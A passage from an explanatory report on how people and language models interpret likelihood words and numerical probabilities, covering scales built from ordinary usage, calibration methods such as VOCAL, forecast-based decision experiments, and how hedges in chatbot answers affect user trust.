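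### A scale built from ordinary usage

An organisation can change the official meanings of its likelihood terms to match what readers already think they mean, instead of teaching readers the official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, using data from the 2014 study. About 350 Americans had given a lowest, best and highest probability for each of four terms, presented outside any sentence.

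Ho and colleagues turned these answers into a scale in two ways. The simpler method uses only the best estimates. It plots how many people chose each probability for "likely" and for "very likely", and puts the boundary between the terms where the two curves cross. The other method uses all three answers to score how well each probability fits a term. Suppose someone says that "likely" means 70%, but could mean anything from 50% to 90%. For that person, 70% scores 1, 60% and 80% score one half, and 50% and 90% score 0. The method then averages these scores across people and assigns each probability to the term with the highest average.

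The table compares the results with three official scales. The American and British intelligence ranges are those that Ho and colleagues list.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | Ordinary usage (best estimates) | Ordinary usage (all three answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
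| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Below 10% ("highly unlikely") | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Official scales define likelihood words differently. An outcome with an 88% chance is "very likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author, and on the British scale it falls in a gap between two terms. A chatbot that summarises an American intelligence report and an IPCC report in the same answer will therefore use the same word in two senses, unless it adds the probability range each source gives for that word.

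Ho and colleagues tested the scales built from American answers on the British and Australian samples. According to Budescu, about 40% of readers' estimates of the terms in IPCC sentences fell within the ordinary-usage ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, although the readers had access to the IPCC's definitions and had never seen the new ones. (A table in the paper by Ho and colleagues gives somewhat higher figures for the new scales, between 41% and 50%.)

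The new ranges are 25 points wide on average, and the IPCC's are about 22. Wider ranges are easier to hit, but this difference is too small to explain much of the gain. The new scales do better mainly because they widen "very likely", the term the IPCC defines most narrowly and furthest from ordinary usage.

The new scales have drawbacks too. On one of them, "likely" starts at 40%, so a system could call an outcome likely when it will probably not happen. Because "very likely" starts at 65% or 75%, a system also cannot distinguish a strong finding from a nearly certain one without more terms. Even on the most favourable figure, half of readers' estimates fall outside the ranges, because people differ too much for any set of definitions to suit them all.

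Likelihood words may also change meaning in translation. *Lost in translation?* compared how British and Chinese readers understood the IPCC's terms. The British readings differed somewhat from the official meanings, while the Chinese ones differed much more and varied more from person to person. In the 2014 study, printing numerical ranges beside the terms made readings in different languages more alike. A developer therefore has more reason to print the ranges if a product is offered in many languages than if it is offered only in English.

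### Severe outcomes

A probability word can also mean different things for different events. Budescu and colleagues cite research by Patt and Schrag, who found that interpretations of these words depend on how severe the event is and differ between the people who use them and the people who hear them.

An outcome's severity could make a reader interpret a likelihood word as meaning either more or less likely. If a leaflet describes both headaches and blindness as "unlikely" side effects, a patient may assume that blindness is rarer, because it nearly always is. But a frightened patient may take the word more seriously for blindness, and one who suspects that doctors use strong words for frightening outcomes just to be safe may discount the warning altogether. The system can't tell how a reader will interpret the word, so likelihood words are least dependable for severe outcomes, where a misunderstanding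 would do the most harm.

Vague descriptions of events make this worse. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vaguer description was responsible, though they note that severity might have contributed. If a system writes "a bad reaction is unlikely", the user has to guess what both "bad" and "unlikely" mean. If it writes "you are unlikely to need hospital treatment", the user only has to guess what "unlikely" means.

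### Negative wording

"Unlikely" causes more trouble than "likely". People interpreted it less consistently than any other term in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. Kent had already seen one reason. A 30% chance that an enemy has a new missile is alarming, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will sound as if there is little to worry about.

Negative words can also make the evidence seem weaker. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. When a low probability was described in negative words (such as "unlikely") rather than positive ones (such as "a small chance"), people thought that scientists agreed less about the outcome and that the statement was less firmly based on evidence. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for people's politics and their beliefs about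 climate change. It undoes the separation that the previous section recommended, because readers who see "very unlikely" may conclude that scientists are divided even when they agree completely that an outcome has a 10% chance.

Rewording a statement from positive to negative also changes the probability that readers infer. The standard reference for how people interpret likelihood words is a set of averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of 52 expressions. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so the average reader infers a probability of arriving on time that is 15 points higher from "your train is unlikely to be late" than from "your train is likely to be on time". A designer who wants consistent answers should decide which form the system uses. The positive form is probably better for risks, because "there is a small chance of a serious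 reaction" keeps the reader's attention on the reaction.

### The meanings models give to the words

Models that learned these words from human writing should have picked up roughly their ordinary meanings, and most have. In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100 (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*). The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models, and each received every question ten times. On average, they put the expressions in the same order as people do, and their figures were close to those of Mosteller and Youtz, though usually a little higher.

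The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. The models' figure may be no worse than the human one, because people split into two groups, one answering near 0% and the other near 50%. Hardly anyone may actually mean 37%, while 51% may reflect one of the word's two common meanings. The most common answer among Wark's analysts was 50%, and Wark also recorded 50% for anyone who thought the word covered everything from 10% to 90%. Neither people nor models use "possible" consistently enough for it to convey a probability.

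Models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do, by a slightly larger margin than "likely" and "probable". The difference was about 2 points and barely reached statistical significance, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. When they asked for an explanation along with the number, most models' answers became steadier, but the differences between models grew. A few small models made large errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a 50% chance, and in one reply it reversed the two ends of the scale and gave 90%.

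### A round trip from number to word

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model translates consistently between numbers and likelihood words. They gave the model a number, such as 70, and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for the number. If 70 produced "likely" and "likely" produced 75, the error was 5 points. They averaged the errors over 150 such trials for each model.

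A model that ignores the question and always ends up at 50 has an average error of 25, so a model with an error near 25 is useless. The error usually can't reach zero either, because a model with a small vocabulary has to use the same phrase for different numbers. With four evenly spaced phrases, for example, each one covers 25 points, and the average distance from the middle of its range is 6.25. In general, the lowest possible average error with k distinct values is 25/k.

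| Model | Average error | Lowest possible with its vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

The large models did well, and newer ones probably do at least as well. Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, which is a problem because companies often choose small models for cheap, high-volume products. A developer can run this test in an afternoon, and a model that fails it should not choose likelihood words on its own.

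Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model uses the words properly when it answers questions. A model can interpret "likely" correctly and still attach it to answers that are right a third of the time. GPT-5 had an average error of only 4.6, yet its hedges on SimpleQA, as described earlier, hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

Petridis and colleagues warn that users will underestimate the probability behind a model's wording, because models assign higher probabilities to these words than people do. That would follow if models estimated a probability and then picked a word to match, but their hedges are only weakly related to their measured confidence, which suggests that they often don't. The gap between models and people in this test is also smaller than the disagreement among people.

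### When a model disagrees with the speaker

A model also has to interpret likelihood words that other people wrote, for example when it summarises a report. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. On statements that nobody could check, seven of the models came closer to the typical human answer than individual people did on average.

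The results changed when the statement was a well-known fact or an obvious falsehood. The question was still what the speaker believed, so whether the statement was true shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed the same bias, but much less of it.

Belem and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary writing. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but it described only a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism.

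ChatGPT was right to doubt the claim about vaccines, but its headline misreported how sure the scientists in the passage were. A system should repeat the source's likelihood word, along with any range the source gives, and put its disagreement in a separate sentence: "The report calls this probable, but large studies have found no such link." All the models in this experiment, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may no longer make this mistake. This is easy to check by giving the system pairs of passages that use the same likelihood word for a true claim and a false one.

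### Learning what a model's words are worth

A developer can count how often a model's answers are right when it calls them "very likely", and might find that it is only 60% of the time. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called VOCAL, which learns a score between 0 and 1 for each phrase from answers marked as right or wrong.

VOCAL first gives each answer a confidence c, which is the average score of the uncertainty phrases in it. It then adjusts the scores to make this quantity, averaged over all the answers, as small as possible:

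$$-\big[z \log c + (1-z)\log(1-c)\big]$$

Here z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The formula penalises high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. Suppose 40 answers each contain "probably" and no other likelihood phrase, and 26 of them are right. Giving "probably" a score of 0.80 produces an average penalty of 0.71, while a score of 0.65 produces the lowest possible penalty, 0.65. So when a phrase appears alone, its best score is the share of answers that were right, in this case 26 out of 40.

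The method becomes more useful when phrases occur together. VOCAL averages their scores, so if "I think" scores 0.60 and "very likely" scores 0.80, an answer with both gets 0.70. Kent would have ignored "I think" and used only the odds for "very likely". Averaging seems better for models, because a model may well add "I think" more often when it is wrong.

Rare phrases are a problem. If "in all probability" appears in only two answers and both are right, the formula pushes its score towards 1. VOCAL therefore adds a second penalty, which pulls the scores of similar phrases together:

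$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j)^2$$

W measures how similar two phrases are, and γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the penalty. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by the short sequences that two phrases share. If these are sequences of three letters, as they almost have to be for phrases this short, then "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences and count as similar, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would then pull "likely" towards "unlikely" but not towards "probable". A developer who copies the method should measure similarity by meaning instead.

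Duan and colleagues compared VOCAL with a table of 115 phrases that they compiled from studies of human readers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's answers with the table gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, so the more confident phrases tended to accompany wrong answers. VOCAL's scores raised the AUROC to about 0.6. The method also beat two measures based on token probabilities in five of six comparisons, and needed only one answer per question. But 0.6 is still weak, and no set of scores can add information that is missing from the model's wording.

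The learned scores differ greatly from the human ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" scored 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. "Almost certain" scored 0.677 (people: 0.92), and "I think" scored 0.710 (people: 0.63). The published scores run from exactly 0, for "likely", to exactly 1, for "absolutely certain", which suggests that someone rescaled them to fill the range. Otherwise, the 0 would mean that every answer containing "likely" was wrong. The scores therefore shouldn't be read as the percentage of answers GPT-4o got right. The order of the phrases is more informative, and it indicates that "I think" from GPT-4o was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely".

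All the models Duan and colleagues tested are out of date, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the newest, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025. Scores learned on one model worked fairly well on others, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, but a developer should still learn new scores for each new model. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase can shift considerably between datasets, so scores learned on one kind of question may not work on another.

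### Which vocabulary to use

A developer can take the meaning of "likely" from a published scale, from surveys of readers or from the model's own record, and the choice changes what users see. Suppose a model writes that the 9:14 train will "very likely" make the connection, but its answers about trains have been right 60% of the time when it used that phrase. A 60% chance is "more likely than not" on the IPCC's scale and "likely" on either scale built from ordinary usage. If the developer leaves the model's wording alone, the traveller sees "very likely" and probably assumes the chance is about 86%.

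Developers need the model's own record to know how often the claims it calls "very likely" turn out to be true. Users can't be expected to learn a meaning that changes with every new version. Once the developer knows that 60% of these claims are true, software or a second model can replace "very likely" with a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%, as in the rewriting system described earlier.

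For the words that users see, the evidence favours a short published scale with boundaries close to ordinary usage. An official scale such as the IPCC's is better for people who already work with it, such as climate officials, and for quoting reports that use it. Most chatbot users have never seen the IPCC's definitions and won't look them up. For them, a boundary of about 75% or 80% for "very likely" will cause fewer misunderstandings than 90%, if the scale has a stronger term, such as "almost certain", for the top. The developer should still publish the scale, because evaluators can't check whether a system uses "likely" correctly without knowing its intended meaning.

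Whatever scale an AI system uses, it should give the numerical range beside the word whenever a misunderstanding would matter. This helped readers more than any table of definitions, and it also works for people who disagree with the developer's idea of "likely".

"Possible" doesn't belong on the scale. Kent wanted to keep it for events that can't be assigned odds, but half of today's readers would still think it implied odds. A system that has no basis for a probability can instead say, "This could happen, but nobody has enough information to say how likely it is."

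## Deciding when to give numbers: evidence from forecasts

A likelihood word may be too vague to act on even if every reader understands it the same way. Suppose a stallholder can rent a canopy for tomorrow's market for £100, and rain would otherwise ruin £500 of stock. Without the canopy, the expected loss is £500 multiplied by the probability of rain, which exceeds the rental cost when that probability is above 20%.

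A stallholder deciding whether to rent a canopy can use a forecast of "a 10% chance of rain" but not "rain is unlikely", because "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers everything from 0 to 33%. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is £50, which is less than the rental price, so the stallholder should save the money. If it is 30%, the expected loss is £150 and the canopy is worth renting.

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If the £100 canopy would save only £400 of the stock, the threshold rises to 25%. The rule minimises average losses over many decisions, so someone who would be bankrupted by a single £500 loss should act at a lower probability.

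Thresholds also differ between people. A neighbour with £2,000 of paper lanterns should rent a canopy whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. At a forecast of 10%, the first stallholder should go without a canopy and the neighbour should rent one, so the same advice would be wrong for one of them. A range can work as well as a single figure if it lies entirely above or below the person's threshold. A forecast of "5–15%" is precise enough for the first stallholder, but "10–30%" is too wide because it includes their threshold.

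### Salting the roads

People may not use probabilities this way in practice. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) studied this with a game about icy roads, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in full. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and either spent $1,000 on salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. The budget was virtual, but good players earned a few real dollars. Everyone saw the actual temperature after each decision.

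One group saw only the forecast temperature. Another also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth saw the temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half of the game and 6.5°F for the other half.

LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that luck didn't count, and subtracted the cost of the best possible choice. These are the results for the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts:

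| Forecast | Excess cost per day | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

Students who saw a percentage or frequency wasted about a third less money than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts somewhat more. They salted on 16% of the days below the threshold and 77% of the days above it, compared with 26% and 70% for the other two groups combined.

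Students who saw numbers still used them imperfectly. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, where salting was just worthwhile, they salted less often than students without numbers. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies said they had weighed the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who described a cut-off put it at around 27% to 31% on average. A 20% chance apparently felt low to them, even though the penalty was six times the cost of salt.

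Anyone who followed the computer's advice every day would have had no excess cost, but the students often ignored it. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation lowered the expected cost of their decisions. In a third, students who saw both the advice and the chance of freezing did better than those who saw only the temperature. But no group in that experiment saw the chance of freezing alone, so it is unclear whether the advice added anything.

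The benefit of the numbers also depended on how accurate the first forecasts were. Among the 134 students who began with the less accurate forecasts, the four groups performed about equally, even after the forecasts improved. If chatbot users react the same way, a product that first shows percentages on topics where it is weak may lead them to disregard the percentages.

### A percentage of what?

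In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues stopped 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York and asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Meteorologists mean that at least a little rain will fall on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in those cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

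The question may have exaggerated the confusion, because the correct option, rain "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", had the oddest wording of the three. But Susan Joslyn and her colleagues later questioned 450 college students in the United States and found the same two misreadings, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Joslyn concluded that only about half of people know the right meaning, Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*.

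Misreading a rain forecast may do little harm. The people Gigerenzer and colleagues questioned said they would take an umbrella at similar chances of rain (56%, 54% or 51% on average), whichever meaning of the forecast they had chosen. Misunderstanding the risks of a medicine can matter more. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious when they were told this instead.

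As a remedy, Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend naming a percentage's reference class, which is the group of cases it refers to. Anyone who gives a percentage should always do this.

A chatbot that writes "I'm 80% sure" doesn't specify what the 80% refers to. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a rash and asks whether a cream will clear it, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, I'm 80% sure." The user could take this to mean that the cream works for 80% of patients, that it will clear 80% of the rash, that 80% of doctors recommend it, or that the chatbot has probably identified the rash correctly. A clearer reply separates what is known about the cream from the doubt about the diagnosis: "In trials, this cream cleared the rash in about 8 out of 10 people with ringworm. I can't tell from the photo whether you have ringworm, so I'd ask a pharmacist to look at it first."

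When the 80% is the model's confidence in its answer, the system could write, "When I'm this confident about questions like yours, about 8 in 10 of my answers are right." It can say this truthfully only if the developer has graded enough of its answers to such questions. "Questions like yours" must also be a narrow enough class, because a model can be much more accurate overall than it is on medicine, as in the example at the start.

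Naming the reference class probably matters less when readers can supply it themselves. Students in the salting game did about equally well with "a 20% chance" and "20 out of 100 days like this". LeClerc suggests this may be because everyone knows there have been many similar nights. But few users know how many similar questions a chatbot has answered.

### Whether numbers cost trust

A developer may worry that users will trust a system less if it puts a range around its figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a figure, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty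 and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, for the four experiments combined.

| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since the number is uncertain. The vague statement probably reduces trust more because readers have to guess whether "somewhat" means 1% or 50%.

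The format matters too. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't make readers think a figure was more uncertain, so a chatbot that writes "around 101,000" doesn't really tell the user that the true number could be anywhere from 68,000 to 132,000. In one of the experiments, "±99,000" lowered trust in the number, but the same range written out after the estimate did not.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, readers judged the figure to be about equally uncertain, perhaps because they didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment. A chatbot can supply that context by adding, for example, that the true figure is probably within 5% of the estimate.

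The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. But this was an easy test, because the range was narrow and these readers already trusted the statisticians.

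Later work supports this result. In spring 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about a statistic that about 17% of people in their seventies infected with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about either current deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The range had no significant effect on trust in either case.

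None of these messages increased trust, so a developer shouldn't expect ranges to do so. The averages may also conceal strong positive and negative reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### When an unlikely event happens

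An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so even a perfectly calibrated system will regularly say "unlikely" about things that then occur. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark examined how this affects the source's credibility. They gave 291 people a volcanologist's forecast that lava travelling 3.5 kilometres was "unlikely", had a "20% likelihood", or both. Participants then learned that the lava had gone further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost least with the number alone and most with the word alone. In two further experiments about fires and floods, a range such as "10–30% likelihood" preserved credibility about as well as a single number.

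When the forecast combined a word and a number, their order seemed to matter. After the lava arrived, people rated "20% likelihood (unlikely)" as more correct than "unlikely" alone, but they did not rate "unlikely (20% likelihood)" as significantly more correct than the word alone. An AI system that gives both should probably put the number first. The format affected people's ratings of the expert but had no overall effect on whether they would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance.

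The likely explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the forecast sounds wrong if the event happens. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality. Teigen (2025) recalls an early demonstration in which one forecaster said it was "possible" that the price of oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first, even though "possible" suggested a lower probability.

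If directionality is the cause, "unlikely" should help a forecaster when the event doesn't happen. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this with 258 people and again with 601, using a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. People rated an adviser who had called a rise "unlikely" worse than one who had given a chance of 20% or 25% if the stock rose, and better if it didn't. For stocks that were "likely" to rise, using the word or a number made no difference.

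These results weaken the case for using numbers to protect a system's credibility. In the larger experiment, the number had an advantage of 0.80 standard deviations after a miss, and the word had one of 0.46 when the forecast proved right. If a quarter of such forecasts miss, the word has a slight advantage on average (0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.15). A company that only wanted its chatbot to be trusted might therefore choose "unlikely". A better reason to use numbers is that users' trust then depends less on the latest outcome, which is weak evidence of whether the probabilities are any good.

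### Phrases that influence decisions

Directional phrases can also change what people do. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, describes research in which people were more willing to recommend a treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though they thought the positive phrase meant a lower probability. A chatbot that writes "there's some chance it will help" may therefore make people more willing to recommend a treatment than one that writes "it isn't certain to help", although the second phrase suggests better odds.

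In another study in the review, people took more precautions against a climate risk, including unnecessary ones, when positive phrases described it. Saying "a small chance" instead of "unlikely" therefore has a drawback, though it otherwise seems the safer way to describe a risk. According to *Combining verbal forecasts*, when two advisers both use a positive phrase such as "there is a chance", people infer a higher probability than either phrase suggests alone, even if both phrases convey low probabilities. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question could therefore become more hopeful simply because both gave the same cautious answer.

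Numbers are not completely neutral either. "A 20% chance that the stock will rise" still draws attention to the rise. Collins and Mandel found that people saw no clear recommendation in low percentages, and they propose that experts give the probability as a number and present any advice separately, with reasons. A chatbot can also state both outcomes: "There's a 20% chance that it rises and an 80% chance that it doesn't."

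### The case for words

Words are more natural and easier to produce than numbers, but most people who prefer to give probabilities in words would rather receive them as numbers, especially when a decision matters. A chatbot can write "20%" as easily as "unlikely", so convenience is a poor reason for it to prefer words. A better reason is that percentages in every sentence would make a conversation tedious. Dhami and Mandel favour precise numbers for important decisions, but they accept that words are good enough for most everyday situations and may even be ideal.

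A number can also be more precise than the evidence supports. If a developer has checked 100 of a system's answers and 80 are right, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The developer can fairly report "about 80%", but reporting "81.5%" would be falsely precise. Rounding or giving a range is better than switching to a word like "likely", which is vaguer than the evidence requires.

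Ranges also have side effects. Dhami and Mandel report that some people assume one end of a range is the most likely value. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting put them at a disadvantage. A system should therefore give a best estimate with the range and tell people when waiting won't help. If there is no basis for any estimate, as with the untested migraine extract, even a wide range would be made up.

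The most serious objection to giving numbers is that many people are poor with them, but these people also have more trouble with likelihood words. Dhami and Mandel found that people with weak numerical skills distinguish less clearly between likelihood phrases and agree less with official definitions. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits of numerical weather forecasts don't depend on higher education.

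Some evidence counts against giving numbers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces the relative risk of dying from cancer. The graph's confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it. An interval around a relative risk is much harder to understand than a 20% chance of frost, so a system should first choose a simple quantity and then decide whether to give a number for it.

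Numbers have one more advantage for developers: an evaluator can score them directly, without first deciding what a word such as "probably" meant.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Weather forecasters issue the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next morning whether they were right. The probabilities in the salting game came from weather records and were reliable. When the forecast chance of freezing was between 10% and 16%, it froze about 11% of the time. The students also had 120 chances to learn how far to trust the forecasts. By contrast, a chatbot may answer a question about tax, then one about a rash and then one about a train, and often neither the user nor the developer finds out whether the answers were right.

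This difference matters because an inaccurate percentage can be worse than none. In the comparison of confidence measures described earlier, Qwen3-4B's stated confidence averaged about 90%, but only 26% of its answers were right. Suppose a user can check an answer for £100 and would lose £500 by acting on a wrong one. By the cost-loss rule, the user should check whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. A user who believes the 90% figure will put that chance at 10% and skip the check, with an expected loss of £370 (74% of £500) instead of paying £100.

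A developer should have the system give percentages only for kinds of questions on which its past answers have been checked, as a forecaster's are. For other questions, it is better to explain what is uncertain and how to check it. When the system passes on someone else's forecast, it should keep the number and say exactly what it refers to, for example "a 30% chance of at least some rain in your town between noon and six".

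The findings on trust are harder to apply to AI systems. People in those experiments were judging official statistics, and AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out that van der Bles and colleagues didn't test probabilities attached to beliefs. A range around an unemployment figure means the truth is probably near the estimate, whereas "I'm 80% sure" means the whole answer may be wrong, and users could well react more strongly to that. Dhami and Mandel listed how AI sources affect people's preference for words or numbers as an open question. The next section covers experiments with chatbot users, which are a better guide.

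The cost-loss rule applies to any source of probabilities, and a chatbot has an advantage over a weather forecaster because it can ask about the user's situation. Hardly any of the students in the salting game worked out their threshold, but a chatbot can do it for the user: "Renting the canopy pays off on average if the chance of rain is above 20%. The forecast chance is 30%, so I'd rent it." This gives the probability and the threshold as well as the advice to the stallholder, who can correct the chatbot if they have less stock at risk than it assumed.

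OpenAI's 2025 instruction not to give percentages unless someone asks is reasonable for casual questions, but it is too restrictive when a user is weighing the cost of a precaution against a possible loss and the system has a reliable probability. For example, someone who asks whether to rent a canopy needs to know the chance of rain, even if they don't ask for it.

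## Wording and placing the statement in an answer

Most chatbot users can't see the model's token probabilities or ask it the same question ten times, so they have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw short-answer trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

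The models' ordinary explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60, so most of the useful information in the token probabilities was missing from the text. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were right.

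In the second experiment, each answer included "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that follows "I am not sure" with three paragraphs of argument may therefore weaken its own warning.

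The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Since this was a simulation, no participant used a system whose wording was reliable throughout, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to it.

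Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning helps only if the user can act on it, for example by looking something up, asking someone or putting off the decision.

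### Why lower trust is not the goal

Lowering people's trust in a model is often not an improvement, even if they overestimate its accuracy. In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 90% of them. If the developer adds a hedge to every answer, acceptance falls to 70%. If the developer instead hedges only 25 answers, users accept 40% of those and 90% of the rest.

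| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| On every answer | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| On 25 answers chosen at random | 62 | 15.5 | 80% |
| On 25 answers, 15 of them wrong | 67 | 10.5 | 86% |

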